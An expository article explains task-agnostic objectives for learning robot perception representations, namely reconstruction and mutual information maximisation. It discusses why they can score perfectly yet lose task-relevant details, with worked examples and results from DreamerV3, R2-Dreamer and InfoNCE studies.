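# Task-agnostic objectives for robot perception and why they are hard to specify

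## What a task-free perception objective is and how it can fail

A task-agnostic objective for robot perception is a formula that scores how well a robot condenses its sensor readings into a shorter internal description, without using labels, rewards or any statement of the robot's task. Researchers want such a formula so that a robot can learn to perceive from its own experience before anyone has decided what the robot is for. But a description can get the best possible score and still be useless, or even harmful, when the robot starts a task.

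### A robot without a teacher

Robots are usually taught to see with data that people have sorted and labeled for what matters, as *Discovering space* (2018) describes. The labels fit one task, and what the robot learns from them transfers poorly to others. Without labels, the robot has a stream of numbers from its camera and a set of motors. *Autonomous Grounding of Visual Field Experience through Sensorimotor Prediction* (2016) compares that stream to static on a screen, and adds that the numbers need not encode an image and that the robot does not know what its motor commands do. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) poses a similar problem for a robot that knows how its body moves but carries an unfamiliar sensor. Nobody supervises it, so the training targets have to come from the data, which depend on where the robot goes. The robot learns by adjusting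 the parameters of a network, and it needs an internal score to determine which adjustments are improvements.

Suppose a household robot must fetch objects and keep clear of people. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the robot, the people, the cups and the doors. The *observation* is the camera's image of part of one room. An *action* is a motor command. A *reward* is a number that scores the state, for instance +1 when the right cup reaches the right person and −100 when the robot hits somebody. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, and the best policy for a given reward has the largest expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

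Learning a policy directly from thousands of pixel values takes a great deal of data, so a learned function, the *encoder*, first turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, often a few hundred. This list, the *representation*, is the policy's only input. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a representation with too much information slows policy learning, while one with too little makes the best policy impossible to learn. Information can also be missing from the image itself, as when a person is behind a closed door. Engineers often respond by using the last several images as input instead of one.

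A task-agnostic objective has to be computed from images and motor commands alone, because engineers train the encoder before the reward is available. If they had the reward, they could train the encoder to increase it.

### Information in bits

Several of the candidate scores count information, in bits. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X measures how uncertain it is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

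A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin with two heads has 0 bits, and two fair coins tossed separately have 2 bits between them. *Mutual information* is the part of the uncertainty about X that goes away when someone learns Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Two fair coins tossed separately have 0 bits of mutual information, because seeing one tells you nothing about the other. If they are glued side by side so that they always land alike, they have 1 bit, because seeing one tells you how the other landed. If they land alike three times in four, seeing one leaves 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the other, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits.

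Now suppose the observation is the two separate coins, and the encoder can store only one binary digit. It can store the first coin, the second coin, or whether the two match. Each of these representations has exactly 1 bit of mutual information with the observation, the most that one digit can carry, so a score based on mutual information rates them equally. If the task turns out to be naming the first coin, only the first representation helps, because the other two carry 0 bits about that coin.

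### Aliasing and sufficiency

An encoder *aliases* two states when it gives both the same representation. Whether aliasing is harmful depends on the task. The household robot can still do its task if its encoder aliases a kitchen with red tiles and the same kitchen with blue ones, because tile colour is a *distractor*, a part of the observation that varies but does not matter for the task. But if the encoder aliases an empty doorway and a doorway with a child in it, the robot could drive into the child.

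Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, turn this into definitions, with the help of a theory of state abstraction that Li, Walsh and Littman published in 2006. Write φ for the encoder and π∗ for the best policy under some reward. A representation is π∗-sufficient for a set of rewards if, for every reward in the set and every pair of states,

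φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies π∗(s₁) = π∗(s₂).

The encoder may merge two states only where the best policy does the same thing in both. This is sufficiency in the plain sense: one can write the best policy as a function of the representation. A stricter condition uses Q∗(s, a), the total reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A representation is Q∗-sufficient if

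φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q∗(s₁, a) = Q∗(s₂, a) for every action a.

Merged states must then agree on what every action is worth, including the bad ones.

Both conditions concern a single encoder, but an objective usually has many *maximisers*, encoders that reach its best possible value. The one-digit coin encoders are an example. Rakelly and colleagues call an objective sufficient for a set of rewards only if every one of its maximisers is sufficient for every reward in the set. They assume data that cover every state and models of unlimited accuracy, so limited data or weak networks cannot explain a failure.

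This is a strict demand, since training may well tend towards the good maximisers without visiting them all. Rakelly and colleagues grant that an insufficient objective can work well on simulated benchmarks. But the network or the data is then responsible for the success, because the good and bad encoders get the same score. The same method may therefore fail on a real robot in a different house.

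### How a perfect score can go with a bad representation

A representation that maximises a task-free perception objective can still be unsuitable for the policy that uses it. It may lack a fact the policy needs, contain that fact in a form the policy cannot read, or lead the policy to a wrong action even though it contains everything the best policy needs.

The easiest failure to picture is a representation that omits a fact the robot needs. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle whose representation leaves out the colour of the stoplight. No amount of later training helps, because the policy receives the same numbers at red and at green. A household robot has the same problem if its representation leaves out the child in the doorway.

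The failure is harder to notice when the representation contains a fact but the policy can't read it, because mutual information doesn't measure how much computation reading takes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from them. An encoder that encrypted every camera image would keep all the information about the child in the doorway, but the policy couldn't use it.

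Xu and colleagues therefore put a limited reader into the definition. They fix a family V of predictors, say all linear functions or all networks of a certain size, and let H_V(Y|X) be the smallest expected error, in negative log-probability, that any member of V makes in predicting Y from X. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that do not see X. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

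If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, but with a smaller family the two can differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this difference for learned encoders, whose output can contain high total information about a fact but low usable information if the fact is encoded in a highly nonlinear form. Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does and a good encoder can. However, someone has to choose V, which amounts to a guess about the policy that will later use the representation.

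A robot can learn the wrong actions from an adequate representation. Suppose it is in the hall, the cup its owner wants is on a table in the kitchen, and an old cup is on a table in the study. Grasping the wanted cup gives a reward of 10 and grasping the old one gives 1, but going to the kitchen carries a penalty of 3 and going to the study a penalty of 1. An encoder that represents both tables identically is π∗-sufficient, because the best action at either table is to grasp and a policy can still go to the kitchen first. But if the robot learns the value of each situation by trial and error, it assigns both tables the same value, v. From the hall, the kitchen then appears to be worth v − 3 and the study v − 1, so the robot chooses the study whatever v is. It gets a total reward of 0 there, when it could have got 7 in the kitchen.

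Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, state the general result from the 2006 theory. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of actions from experience, can settle on an inferior policy if the abstraction preserves only the best action, but it reaches the best policy if the abstraction preserves the optimal value of every action. They add that methods that search policies directly may still be effective with the weaker abstraction, so whether a representation leads to a poor policy depends partly on the method that uses it.

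### Collapse

Prediction gives the simplest case of a perfect score with nothing behind it. Predicting the next camera image pixel by pixel pushes a model to capture background detail that is often irrelevant for control, so many recent methods predict the next representation instead. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, write f for the encoder, zₜ = f(oₜ) for the representation of the image at time t, and g for a *world model*, which here predicts the next representation from the current one and the action aₜ. Training lowers the average of

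‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − f(oₜ₊₁)‖²

This is a loss, so lower is better. Suppose f returns the same list of numbers z∗ for every image, and g also returns z∗. The difference is then zero at every step, which is the lowest possible loss. This outcome is called *collapse*, a term that also covers encoders whose output is nearly constant. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of objective for economic populations, describes the constant representation as perfectly predictable and uninformative for the policy. A constant representation aliases every pair of states, and its entropy is 0, so it has 0 bits of mutual information with anything. The encoder can collapse because it produces its own target and can make prediction easy by removing whatever there was to predict.

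The common remedy is to add a term to the objective that penalizes a constant encoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) pushes the representations of the training images towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which a constant encoder cannot match because it maps every image to the same point. Ivashkov and colleagues use *inverse dynamics*, in which a second model must predict the action from the representations before and after it. If these are always identical, the second model can do no better than predict the average action.

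Preventing collapse, where the encoder gives every input the same representation, does not guarantee a good representation. Planners that use these representations often work without a reward. They encode an image of the goal and choose the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to it. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) argues that preventing collapse does not make these distances meaningful, although the planner relies on them. If the encoder places a tipped cup close to an upright one, the planner will treat spilled tea as a near success, even when the two representations differ enough to be told apart on careful inspection.

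### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train on a frozen representation to predict a known quantity, such as the distance to the nearest person. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that training a probe can be seen as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the quantity. If the probe predicts the quantity well on new images, the representation probably encodes it in a form that this probe can read.

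When a probe succeeds, the information is probably in the representation, but the probe may instead have memorised the labels. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Another check is to train the probe on a network with random weights, since even random features retain a good deal of information about the input. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the information may be present in a form that the probe can't use. Suppose that one number in the representation is near 0 when the doorway is free and near either −1 or +1 when someone is in it. A linear probe on that number fails because no single threshold separates the two cases, but a slightly larger network can separate them easily.

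Success with a simple probe is better evidence that a policy could use a fact than success with a powerful one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to a scavenger hunt, where if a child can follow the clues, surely I can too, but I can't conclude that just because somebody can. A probe's success does not show that the policy does use the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing and recommends intervention, for example deleting the direction that the probe found and watching whether behaviour changes. Unchanged behaviour still proves little, because a second copy of the fact may survive elsewhere in the representation.

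Probing a robot's representation has two further limits. Someone has to choose what to probe for, and that choice brings back some of the task knowledge that the objective left out. A probe can also separate tipped cups from upright ones without error even when the distances the planner uses don't distinguish them.

### The candidate objectives

*Reconstruction* requires that a second network can redraw the image from the representation, and it is appealing because the image itself is the training target. Maximizing the *mutual information* between image and representation aims to keep as much information as possible, and the same formula applies to any kind of sensor. *Compression* prefers the model that gives the data the shortest description. It draws on the view, which *Information theory and learning* credits to Rissanen, that learning a model of data is a way of encoding them. *Predictive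 information*, the mutual information between the past and the future of a data stream, leaves out everything that has no bearing on what comes next, and *Information theory and learning* argues that an organism has no use for what is left out. *Empowerment*, the largest mutual information that a robot's actions can have with its later sensor readings, attracted roboticists because it ties perception to what the robot can bring about. *Invariance* requires the representation to stay the same when someone recolours, crops or rotates the image, so engineers can specify what to ignore without specifying the task.

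## Reconstruction: small targets in large images

To score an encoder by reconstruction, engineers train it together with a second network, the *decoder*, which receives only the representation and has to redraw the image from it. Write f for the encoder, d for the decoder and oᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. Training lowers the average, over all images, of

‖d(f(o)) − o‖² = Σᵢ (d(f(o))ᵢ − oᵢ)²

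This is the *reconstruction loss*. A constant encoder has a high loss because the decoder must output the same image for every input, so reconstruction needs no extra term to prevent collapse. But the sum weights every pixel equally, so an object's contribution to the loss depends on how many pixels it covers and how strongly it contrasts with the background, not on whether the robot should avoid it.

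### Nine pixels against four thousand

Robot-learning systems often shrink the camera image to 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in all. Suppose the images are greyscale, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the household robot is looking down a long hall. A child at the far end covers a block of 3 by 3 pixels and differs in brightness from the floor behind by 1, the maximum.

If the decoder leaves out the child and draws bare floor, nine pixels are each wrong by 1, for a total squared error of 9 × 1² = 9. If it draws the child perfectly but gets the brightness of the other 4,087 pixels wrong by 5% of the range, the total is 4,087 × 0.05² ≈ 10.2. A cloud passing the window could change the brightness that much, and few people would notice it in the picture. Yet an encoder that can represent only the child or the lighting gets a lower error by representing the lighting. At half the contrast, leaving the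 child out would produce an error of only 2.25, and a 2.4% error in background brightness would exceed that.

The child also takes more bits to represent than the change in lighting. A 3 by 3 block fits into the image in 62 × 62 = 3,844 places, so encoding its position takes almost 12 bits, whereas one bit is enough to record whether the light is 5% up or 5% down. If the representation encodes only which quarter of the image contains the child, the decoder can do no better than tint that quarter very faintly, which lowers the error by less than 0.1 units. Training therefore provides almost no signal to improve the representation of the child until the position is nearly exact.

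In *FOCUS*, Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV2, a world model that learns by reconstruction, on simulated robot manipulation. The 64 by 64 pixel images showed a robot arm with objects such as a can and a banana. The decoder drew the objects as a "cloudy presence", which the researchers attributed to the lack of a significant error signal. When the representation doesn't determine where an object is, the decoder minimises expected squared error by producing the average of all the possible images, which is blurry.

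### Reconstruction inside a world model

DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, is the usual standard of comparison for this approach. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes how it keeps a running memory hₜ, which a sequence model updates from the previous memory, representation and action. The encoder combines this memory with the new image to produce the representation zₜ, and another network predicts zₜ from the memory alone. From hₜ and zₜ together, the decoder reconstructs the image, and two small networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. The policy then trains on sequences that the world model generates, so it never sees an image directly. As *MuDreamer* (2024) points out, the pixel loss forces all information about the observations through the model's hidden state, which is how that information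 reaches the policy.

In outline, the loss is

L = image error + reward error + continuation error + dynamics term + 0.1 × representation term

The dynamics term trains the predictor to match the encoder's output, and the representation term trains the encoder to produce output that is easy to predict. These two terms alone would encourage collapse. The image error counteracts this, and Hafner and colleagues also switch both terms off whenever they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

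The representation term penalizes detail, and its weight can determine whether the encoder keeps a small object. Suppose the image error is half the squared error, as it is for pixels with Gaussian noise of unit variance, and the child appears at a random place in every frame. The place is unpredictable, so representing it adds ln 3,844 ≈ 8.3 nats to the representation term and reduces the image error by about 4.5. At full weight, the best encoder leaves the child out, however large the network is. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.8, and the best encoder keeps the child. Hafner and colleagues describe the same dilemma more generally. Complex scenes need a strong term because they are full of detail that control doesn't need, while simple graphics in which single pixels matter need a weak one. Earlier world models required adjusting the weight to the environment, but Hafner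 and colleagues found that a small weight together with the 1-nat cutoff worked across all their domains.

### What happens when the target shrinks

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMC-Subtle, a benchmark for testing whether DreamerV3 still misses small objects. It consists of five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, with the objects that matter shrunk to a few pixels.

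| Task | What the robot must do | What they shrank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | Guide a two-link arm to a target | Target, to 1/3 |
| Ball in cup | Swing a tethered ball into a cup | Ball and string width, to 1/12 |
| Cartpole | Swing up a pole on a cart and balance it | Pole width, to 1/20 |
| Finger turn | Spin a two-link finger to touch a target | Target, to 1/2 |
| Point mass | Move a point mass to the centre | Point mass, to 1/6 |

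DreamerV3 does well on some of these tasks at the original sizes. *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a competing method, lists its score as 971 out of 1,000 for catching the ball, but only 725 for swinging up the pole.

R2-Dreamer is DreamerV3 without the decoder. In its place Morihira and colleagues use a loss adapted from Barlow Twins, a method for learning image features without labels. The encoder first turns the image into a list of numbers, the embedding eₜ. A linear layer turns the model's state, (hₜ, zₜ), into a list of the same length, kₜ. Over a batch of 1,024 frames, they compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ between the i-th number in k and the j-th number in e, and training lowers

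L_BT = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²,  with α = 0.0005.

The first sum is zero when every number in the embedding can be recovered from the model's state. The second is zero when no number in one list is correlated with a number at a different position in the other, which discourages the model from storing the same information many times. The first sum also penalizes collapse, because a constant has no correlation with anything, so every entry adds 1.

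Correlation also ignores scale, so a number in the embedding that tracks nine pixels counts as much as one that tracks four thousand. This may be why the loss suits small objects. However, an embedding made entirely of uncorrelated background features could bring L_BT to zero just as well, so this objective too can be optimised by an embedding that omits the target.

In the experiments, R2-Dreamer did retain information about the target. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard Control Suite tasks and on 50 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. On DMC-Subtle, it did substantially better than DreamerV3 and better than the other methods tested. Morihira and colleagues also covered parts of the image in the Reacher task to see which ones influenced the policy. R2-Dreamer's policy depended mainly on the region around the target, while the other methods' policies were influenced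 by a wider area. R2-Dreamer also trained faster, taking 4.4 hours for a million steps, compared with 7.0 for their own version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the original DreamerV3 code.

Morihira and colleagues attribute the gap to large, irrelevant regions, such as the background, that dominate the reconstruction signal. This is probably only part of the explanation. The background hardly changes in these five tasks, and a decoder can memorise a fixed background without using any of the representation's capacity. The rest of the image is mostly the moving arm, cart or cup, which still covers far more pixels than the shrunken target. The target's share of the error is tiny either way, so the result supports the argument from pixel counts, but not necessarily the explanation based on backgrounds.

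Many decoder-free methods instead avoid collapse by randomly shifting the training images by a few pixels and requiring the representations of the shifted copies to agree. In an ablation, Morihira and colleagues removed the shifts from DreamerPro, one such method, and its performance dropped sharply. When they added shifts to R2-Dreamer, performance improved only marginally on the standard tasks and got significantly worse on DMC-Subtle. A shift that hardly changes the view of a large arm can push a tiny target out of the frame, or train the encoder to ignore small displacements that the policy needs.

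R2-Dreamer is not fully task-agnostic, though. It keeps DreamerV3's losses for reward, continuation and value, which also train the encoder. In Reacher the reward depends on the distance to the target, so predicting it well requires the target to be in the representation. DreamerV3 has the same losses and still did worse, which means the choice of visual loss matters. Reward alone was not enough, since a version with neither a decoder nor a replacement for it did poorly on the standard tasks. But every variant trains with reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Barlow Twins loss would have kept the target by itself.

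*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer without reward, on a different problem. A geometric figure appears over random frames of video. The robot's actions change the figure's shape, colour and size, while its position jumps at random. Probes could read the position from DreamerV3's representation almost without error, even though it doesn't help predict anything. The shape, however, was lost over 15 steps of imagined future. In R2-Dreamer, attributes were already degraded when the encoder had just seen the image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its loss providing too little training signal when the background is random. The figures are much larger than the targets in DMC-Subtle, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it makes it less likely that removing the decoder is enough to make an encoder keep what matters.

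### Pixel variance and useful features

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) had already examined the problem for image classification in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They begin with a linear encoder and decoder, because the best solution in that case is known to be principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most, then the next such direction, and so on, keeping as many directions as the representation has numbers. The variance along each omitted direction adds to the loss.

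In the hall, changing the light by 5% up or down varies the image along a single direction, with a variance of about 10.2. The child's random position contributes a total variance of about 9, but this is spread over thousands of directions, none with a variance above roughly 0.02. A linear encoder would therefore represent the light first, and the child only after every other change in the picture with a variance above 0.02.

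Balestriero and LeCun measured where the useful information lies in real photographs. They filtered the images in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and trained an ordinary classifier on the result. The classifier reached 45% accuracy when they kept only the highest-variance directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance. It reached 55% when they kept only the lowest-variance directions, which account for 20%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.) In datasets without backgrounds, the features that serve reconstruction also serve classification. The mismatch between the two grew with busier backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution, and a robot's camera images are likely to have at least busy backgrounds and high resolution.

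A large enough autoencoder (an encoder paired with a decoder) has room for both kinds of features. But Balestriero and LeCun found that training learns the high-variance directions exponentially faster, so the useful ones come last. This may help explain why DreamerV3 misses tiny targets even though its representation has room for them. Engineers who stop training when the reconstructed images look good may therefore stop too early.

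They then show that two representations can differ greatly in usefulness even when their reconstruction error is the same. They trained two autoencoders of the same design on ten classes of photographs, and both reached the same error on the training images and on new ones. A classifier reached about 50% accuracy using one representation and almost 90% using the other. Somebody choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have no reason to prefer either. The better autoencoder had an additional loss based on the class labels, so the experiment doesn't show that reconstruction would find the good solution by itself.

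Balestriero and LeCun call for extra guidance. The label-free kind they study involves damaging the input and training the decoder to produce the undamaged image. Hiding patches of the image helps considerably. In the masked autoencoders they cite, it raises accuracy on the large ImageNet collection from about 50% to 74%. But the best patch size varied from one dataset to another, and on a set of handwritten Arabic digits, every mask larger than a single pixel made results worse. Adding Gaussian noise to the pixels provably makes no difference in the linear case, whatever the task. Engineers can thus rule out some kinds of damage in advance, but they need to know something about the task to choose among the rest.

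The remedy in Ferraro and colleagues similarly requires a person to decide which objects are of interest. Their model reconstructs each object separately, behind a mask that hides the rest of the scene, so the table no longer outweighs a small object in the reconstruction error. It reconstructed objects more accurately than Dreamer and had a higher average score over six manipulation tasks. The person's choice determines the masks, whether they come from the simulator or from a segmentation model prompted with the object to find.

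### The case for reconstruction

These problems don't arise with perfect reconstruction. If the decoder can redraw every image exactly, the encoder must give different images different encodings, and a policy with enough computing power could recover anything the camera recorded. But this guarantee holds only at zero error. An encoder that leaves out the child in the hall and gets everything else right has an average squared error of 0.0022 per pixel, which would look excellent on a training curve.

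Reconstruction works better in practice than the arithmetic suggests. With a single set of training settings, DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, including simulated robots, Atari games and mazes. It was also the first system to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch without human data. To find out which part of the loss was responsible, Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction signal from shaping the representation in one test, and the reward and value signals in another. On 14 varied tasks, performance depended mainly on reconstruction. This is good evidence that a useful representation can be learned mostly from a task-free objective, and it counts against any plan to keep only what predicts reward.

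Ordinary backgrounds don't seem to hurt either. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, trained DreamerV3 on eight Control Suite tasks, once with full images and once with everything but the robot and the task objects blanked out. The average score was 767 with full images and 769 with the blanked ones. Reconstruction works well when the background stays fixed, so the difficult cases are those with tiny targets or large parts of the image that keep changing.

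Methods without a decoder have also failed. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) compares several of them on Crafter, a simplified relative of *Minecraft* whose score rises most when the player achieves something new. DreamerV3 scores 14.5%. MuDreamer, which trains its world model by predicting actions and values instead of pixels, scores 7.3%, and DreamerPro scores 4.7%. Yet MuDreamer had matched DreamerV3 on Atari and the Control Suite, and had beaten it when the backgrounds were natural video. Hauri and Zenke suspect that actions carry too weak a signal in Crafter. Which loss works better evidently depends on the environment, and an engineer can't tell from the losses themselves which one to use.

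Their own method, Dreamer-CDP, predicts the embedding of the next image from the model's memory. It scored 16.2%, which is on par with DreamerV3 given the spread between runs. Removing the prediction loss, which left no visual objective, lowered the score to 3.2%. When they kept the prediction loss but stopped the reward from shaping the representation, the score fell only to 12.7%, so most of the performance came from the task-free part of the training. However, Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward than DreamerV3, 9.8 against 11.7. Hauri and Zenke tested Dreamer-CDP only in Crafter, so their result doesn't show how it would perform with a ball a twelfth of the usual size.

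## Mutual information: digits encoded without loss and made harder to read

Counting bits instead of pixels would reverse the result in the hall. The child's position carries almost 12 bits and the change in lighting only 1, however many pixels each affects. An encoder that can store only one of the two gets more mutual information with the image by storing the child's position.

Linsker's *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* gives the name InfoMax to the general rule of choosing, from a set of allowed mappings, the one whose output has the most mutual information with its input. The result depends on the allowed set. In Linsker's example, each output is a weighted sum of a row of inputs, plus noise. If the weights can grow without limit, so can the information, because the noise becomes small relative to the signal. With a cap on the weights,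 the rule determines how strongly a filter responds to each spatial frequency but leaves the phases (the positions of the waves) free, so filters with quite different shapes get the same score. Linsker determined the phases by adding an assumption from biology that long connections are noisier than short ones.

Bits of camera noise also count as much as bits about the child. Suppose the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness is random. A 12-bit representation that stores this digit for twelve pixels has 12 bits of mutual information with the image, while one that stores the child's position has 11.9. *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization* (Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem for image classification and proposes maximising the average mutual information between the representation and each patch of the image, so that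 noise in one patch adds nothing to the score for the others. This favours facts that many patches share, but a child at the far end of the hall may appear in only one.

### Two views and a matching game

Most later methods compare two views of the same scene, such as two crops of an image or the pictures from two cameras. Each view has its own encoder, g₁ or g₂, and training tries to maximise

I(g₁(X₁); g₂(X₂))

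Noise that differs between the views no longer helps, and the calculation uses the two short representations, not the full images. Since processing can't create mutual information, the mutual information between the representations is at most the information they together have about the whole scene. Increasing it therefore raises a lower bound on the InfoMax score.

Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so engineers maximise an estimate. The usual one, InfoNCE, is a matching game. Take K pairs of encoded views, (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), and train a second network, the *critic* f, to give matching pairs high values and all other combinations low ones. The estimate is the average over many batches of

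(1/K) Σᵢ log [ e^{f(xᵢ,yᵢ)} / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^{f(xᵢ,yⱼ)}) ]

If the critic can't tell the candidates apart, every fraction is 1 and the estimate is 0. If the critic always finds the right partner with confidence, the estimate approaches log K, where K is the number of pairs. For 128 pairs, that is 7 bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi et al., 2025) proves that the estimate falls short of the true value for any finite K. When the mutual information is 2 bits, InfoNCE reaches at most 1.19 bits with 4 pairs and 1.93 bits with 64.

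### Why scrambling costs nothing

Even an exact calculation of mutual information could not tell a clear code from a scrambled one. Let Z be a representation of the image X, and let h be any invertible map, meaning that each output of h comes from exactly one input. Anyone who knows Z can compute h(Z), and anyone who knows h(Z) can undo h and recover Z. Both therefore leave the same uncertainty about the image, H(X|h(Z)) = H(X|Z), and so

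I(X; h(Z)) = H(X) − H(X|h(Z)) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = I(X; Z)

The encoder that encrypts every camera image is one example, with the encryption as h.

Suppose a household robot's representation gives the distance to the nearest person as a whole number from 0 to 15, all equally likely. This number carries 4 bits. If a fixed, shuffled table then turns 0 into 11, 1 into 2, 2 into 14 and so on, the result still carries 4 bits and is still sufficient for any task that depends on the distance, because the table never merges two distances. But with the original number, the policy can brake whenever the value is below 4, and if it has practised at distances 3 and 5, it can make a good guess about what to do at 4, whereas with the shuffled number it must learn sixteen separate cases.

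### Digits cut in half

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, created this situation with real images. They split each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset into two views, a top half and a bottom half of 392 pixels each. After training, they froze the encoder for the top half and trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from its output. The same kind of classifier gets about 85% right from the raw pixels of the top half. Small networks trained with labels reach about 94%, so a good encoder has room to improve on the pixels.

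Each encoder was a 30-layer RealNVP, a network that is invertible by construction. Each layer leaves part of its input unchanged, and a small network uses that part to compute a shift for the rest. Subtracting the same shift undoes the layer, whatever the small network's weights. The mutual information between the two encoded halves therefore stayed the same throughout training, and every possible encoder maximised it. Training would have had nothing to improve if the researchers had been able to maximise the exact quantity.

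They maximised two common estimates of mutual information, InfoNCE and NWJ, in separate runs. Both the estimates and the classifier's accuracy rose during training, and the classifier became more accurate than one using raw pixels. The true mutual information never changed, so the improvement must have come from the way the estimates differ from it.

Tschannen and colleagues then trained an encoder of the same design to be as unhelpful as possible, this time without estimating mutual information. A linear classifier learned to name the digit from the encoder's output, while the encoder learned to push the classifier's answers towards equal probability for all ten digits. The encoder was initially close to a copy of the pixels, so its accuracy started at the 85% baseline. When the researchers froze it and trained a new linear classifier on its output, that classifier did significantly worse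 than one trained on raw pixels. The encoder had still lost no information, and its mutual information was as high as that of the good encoders.

The experiment shows that the objective doesn't penalize such an encoder, but not that ordinary training would produce one, since this encoder was deliberately trained with labels to make the digits harder to classify. Tschannen and colleagues also consider using PNG compression for both encoders. PNG is lossless, so it would preserve all the mutual information too, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels because the meaning of each bit depends on the others.

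Tschannen and colleagues accept that a highly nonlinear classifier could do better, but they argue that relying on one defeats the purpose of learning a representation, which is to make later tasks learnable from few examples.

### Worse estimates, better features

In the next experiment, Tschannen and colleagues added the same random noise to both halves of each image. Because the halves shared the noise, an encoder had to preserve it to maximise the true mutual information. They used a network that could be either invertible or not, and initialised it to nearly copy its input, which maximises mutual information. During training, the estimated mutual information and the classification accuracy rose again, but the network became steadily harder to invert, apparently because it was suppressing much of the noise. Suppressing noise helps a network recognise digits but lowers the true mutual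 information. However, a network can become harder to invert without losing information, so the experiment shows a tendency to move away from the maximum but doesn't prove that the true mutual information fell.

They also varied the critic. Encoders trained with the most flexible critic barely beat raw pixels, even though a more flexible critic can bring the estimate closer to the true value. The best features came from the simplest critic, which compares weighted sums of the two representations, although its NWJ estimate was the lowest. If information were what mattered, the more flexible critic should have led to better features. A likely reason it didn't is that a flexible critic can unscramble a complicated code, whereas a simple one can match the views only if the encoder represents the shared facts so that a weighted sum can recover them, which is also what a linear classifier needs.

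The encoder's design also mattered. Tschannen and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network of similar size until both had the same estimated mutual information. The convolutional encoder gave clearly higher accuracy, even though the two designs do equally well when trained directly with labels. The critic and encoder comparisons showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

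"On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning" concludes that mutual information alone cannot account for the success of these methods, which depends strongly on the encoder's design and the form of the estimate. The paper suggests viewing InfoNCE as a way to arrange examples by similarity. InfoNCE rises when matching views score higher than mismatched ones, and with a simple critic it is equivalent to a loss that researchers already used to place related images close together. This would explain why simple critics work well despite measuring information poorly, since they are reasonable measures of similarity.

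InfoNCE is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true mutual information only if the pairs in a batch are independent. Tschannen and colleagues show that it can be too high when they aren't. This is a further problem for robots, because frames from a single drive through a house are far from independent.

### Better estimates since 2019

In 2019 it was still an open question whether more accurate estimates of mutual information would produce better features. Ryu and colleagues tested this by adding an option to the critic's matching game for when none of the candidates is the right partner. On benchmarks with known mutual information between 2 and 10 bits, this modified version of InfoNCE gave the most accurate estimates of those they compared. They then trained encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With a linear probe, ordinary InfoNCE reached 65.98% accuracy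 and the modified version 65.74%, so inaccurate estimates were evidently not what had limited the features. Another objective, which in theory has the same ideal critic as the modified version, reached only 4.33%, probably because training went badly.

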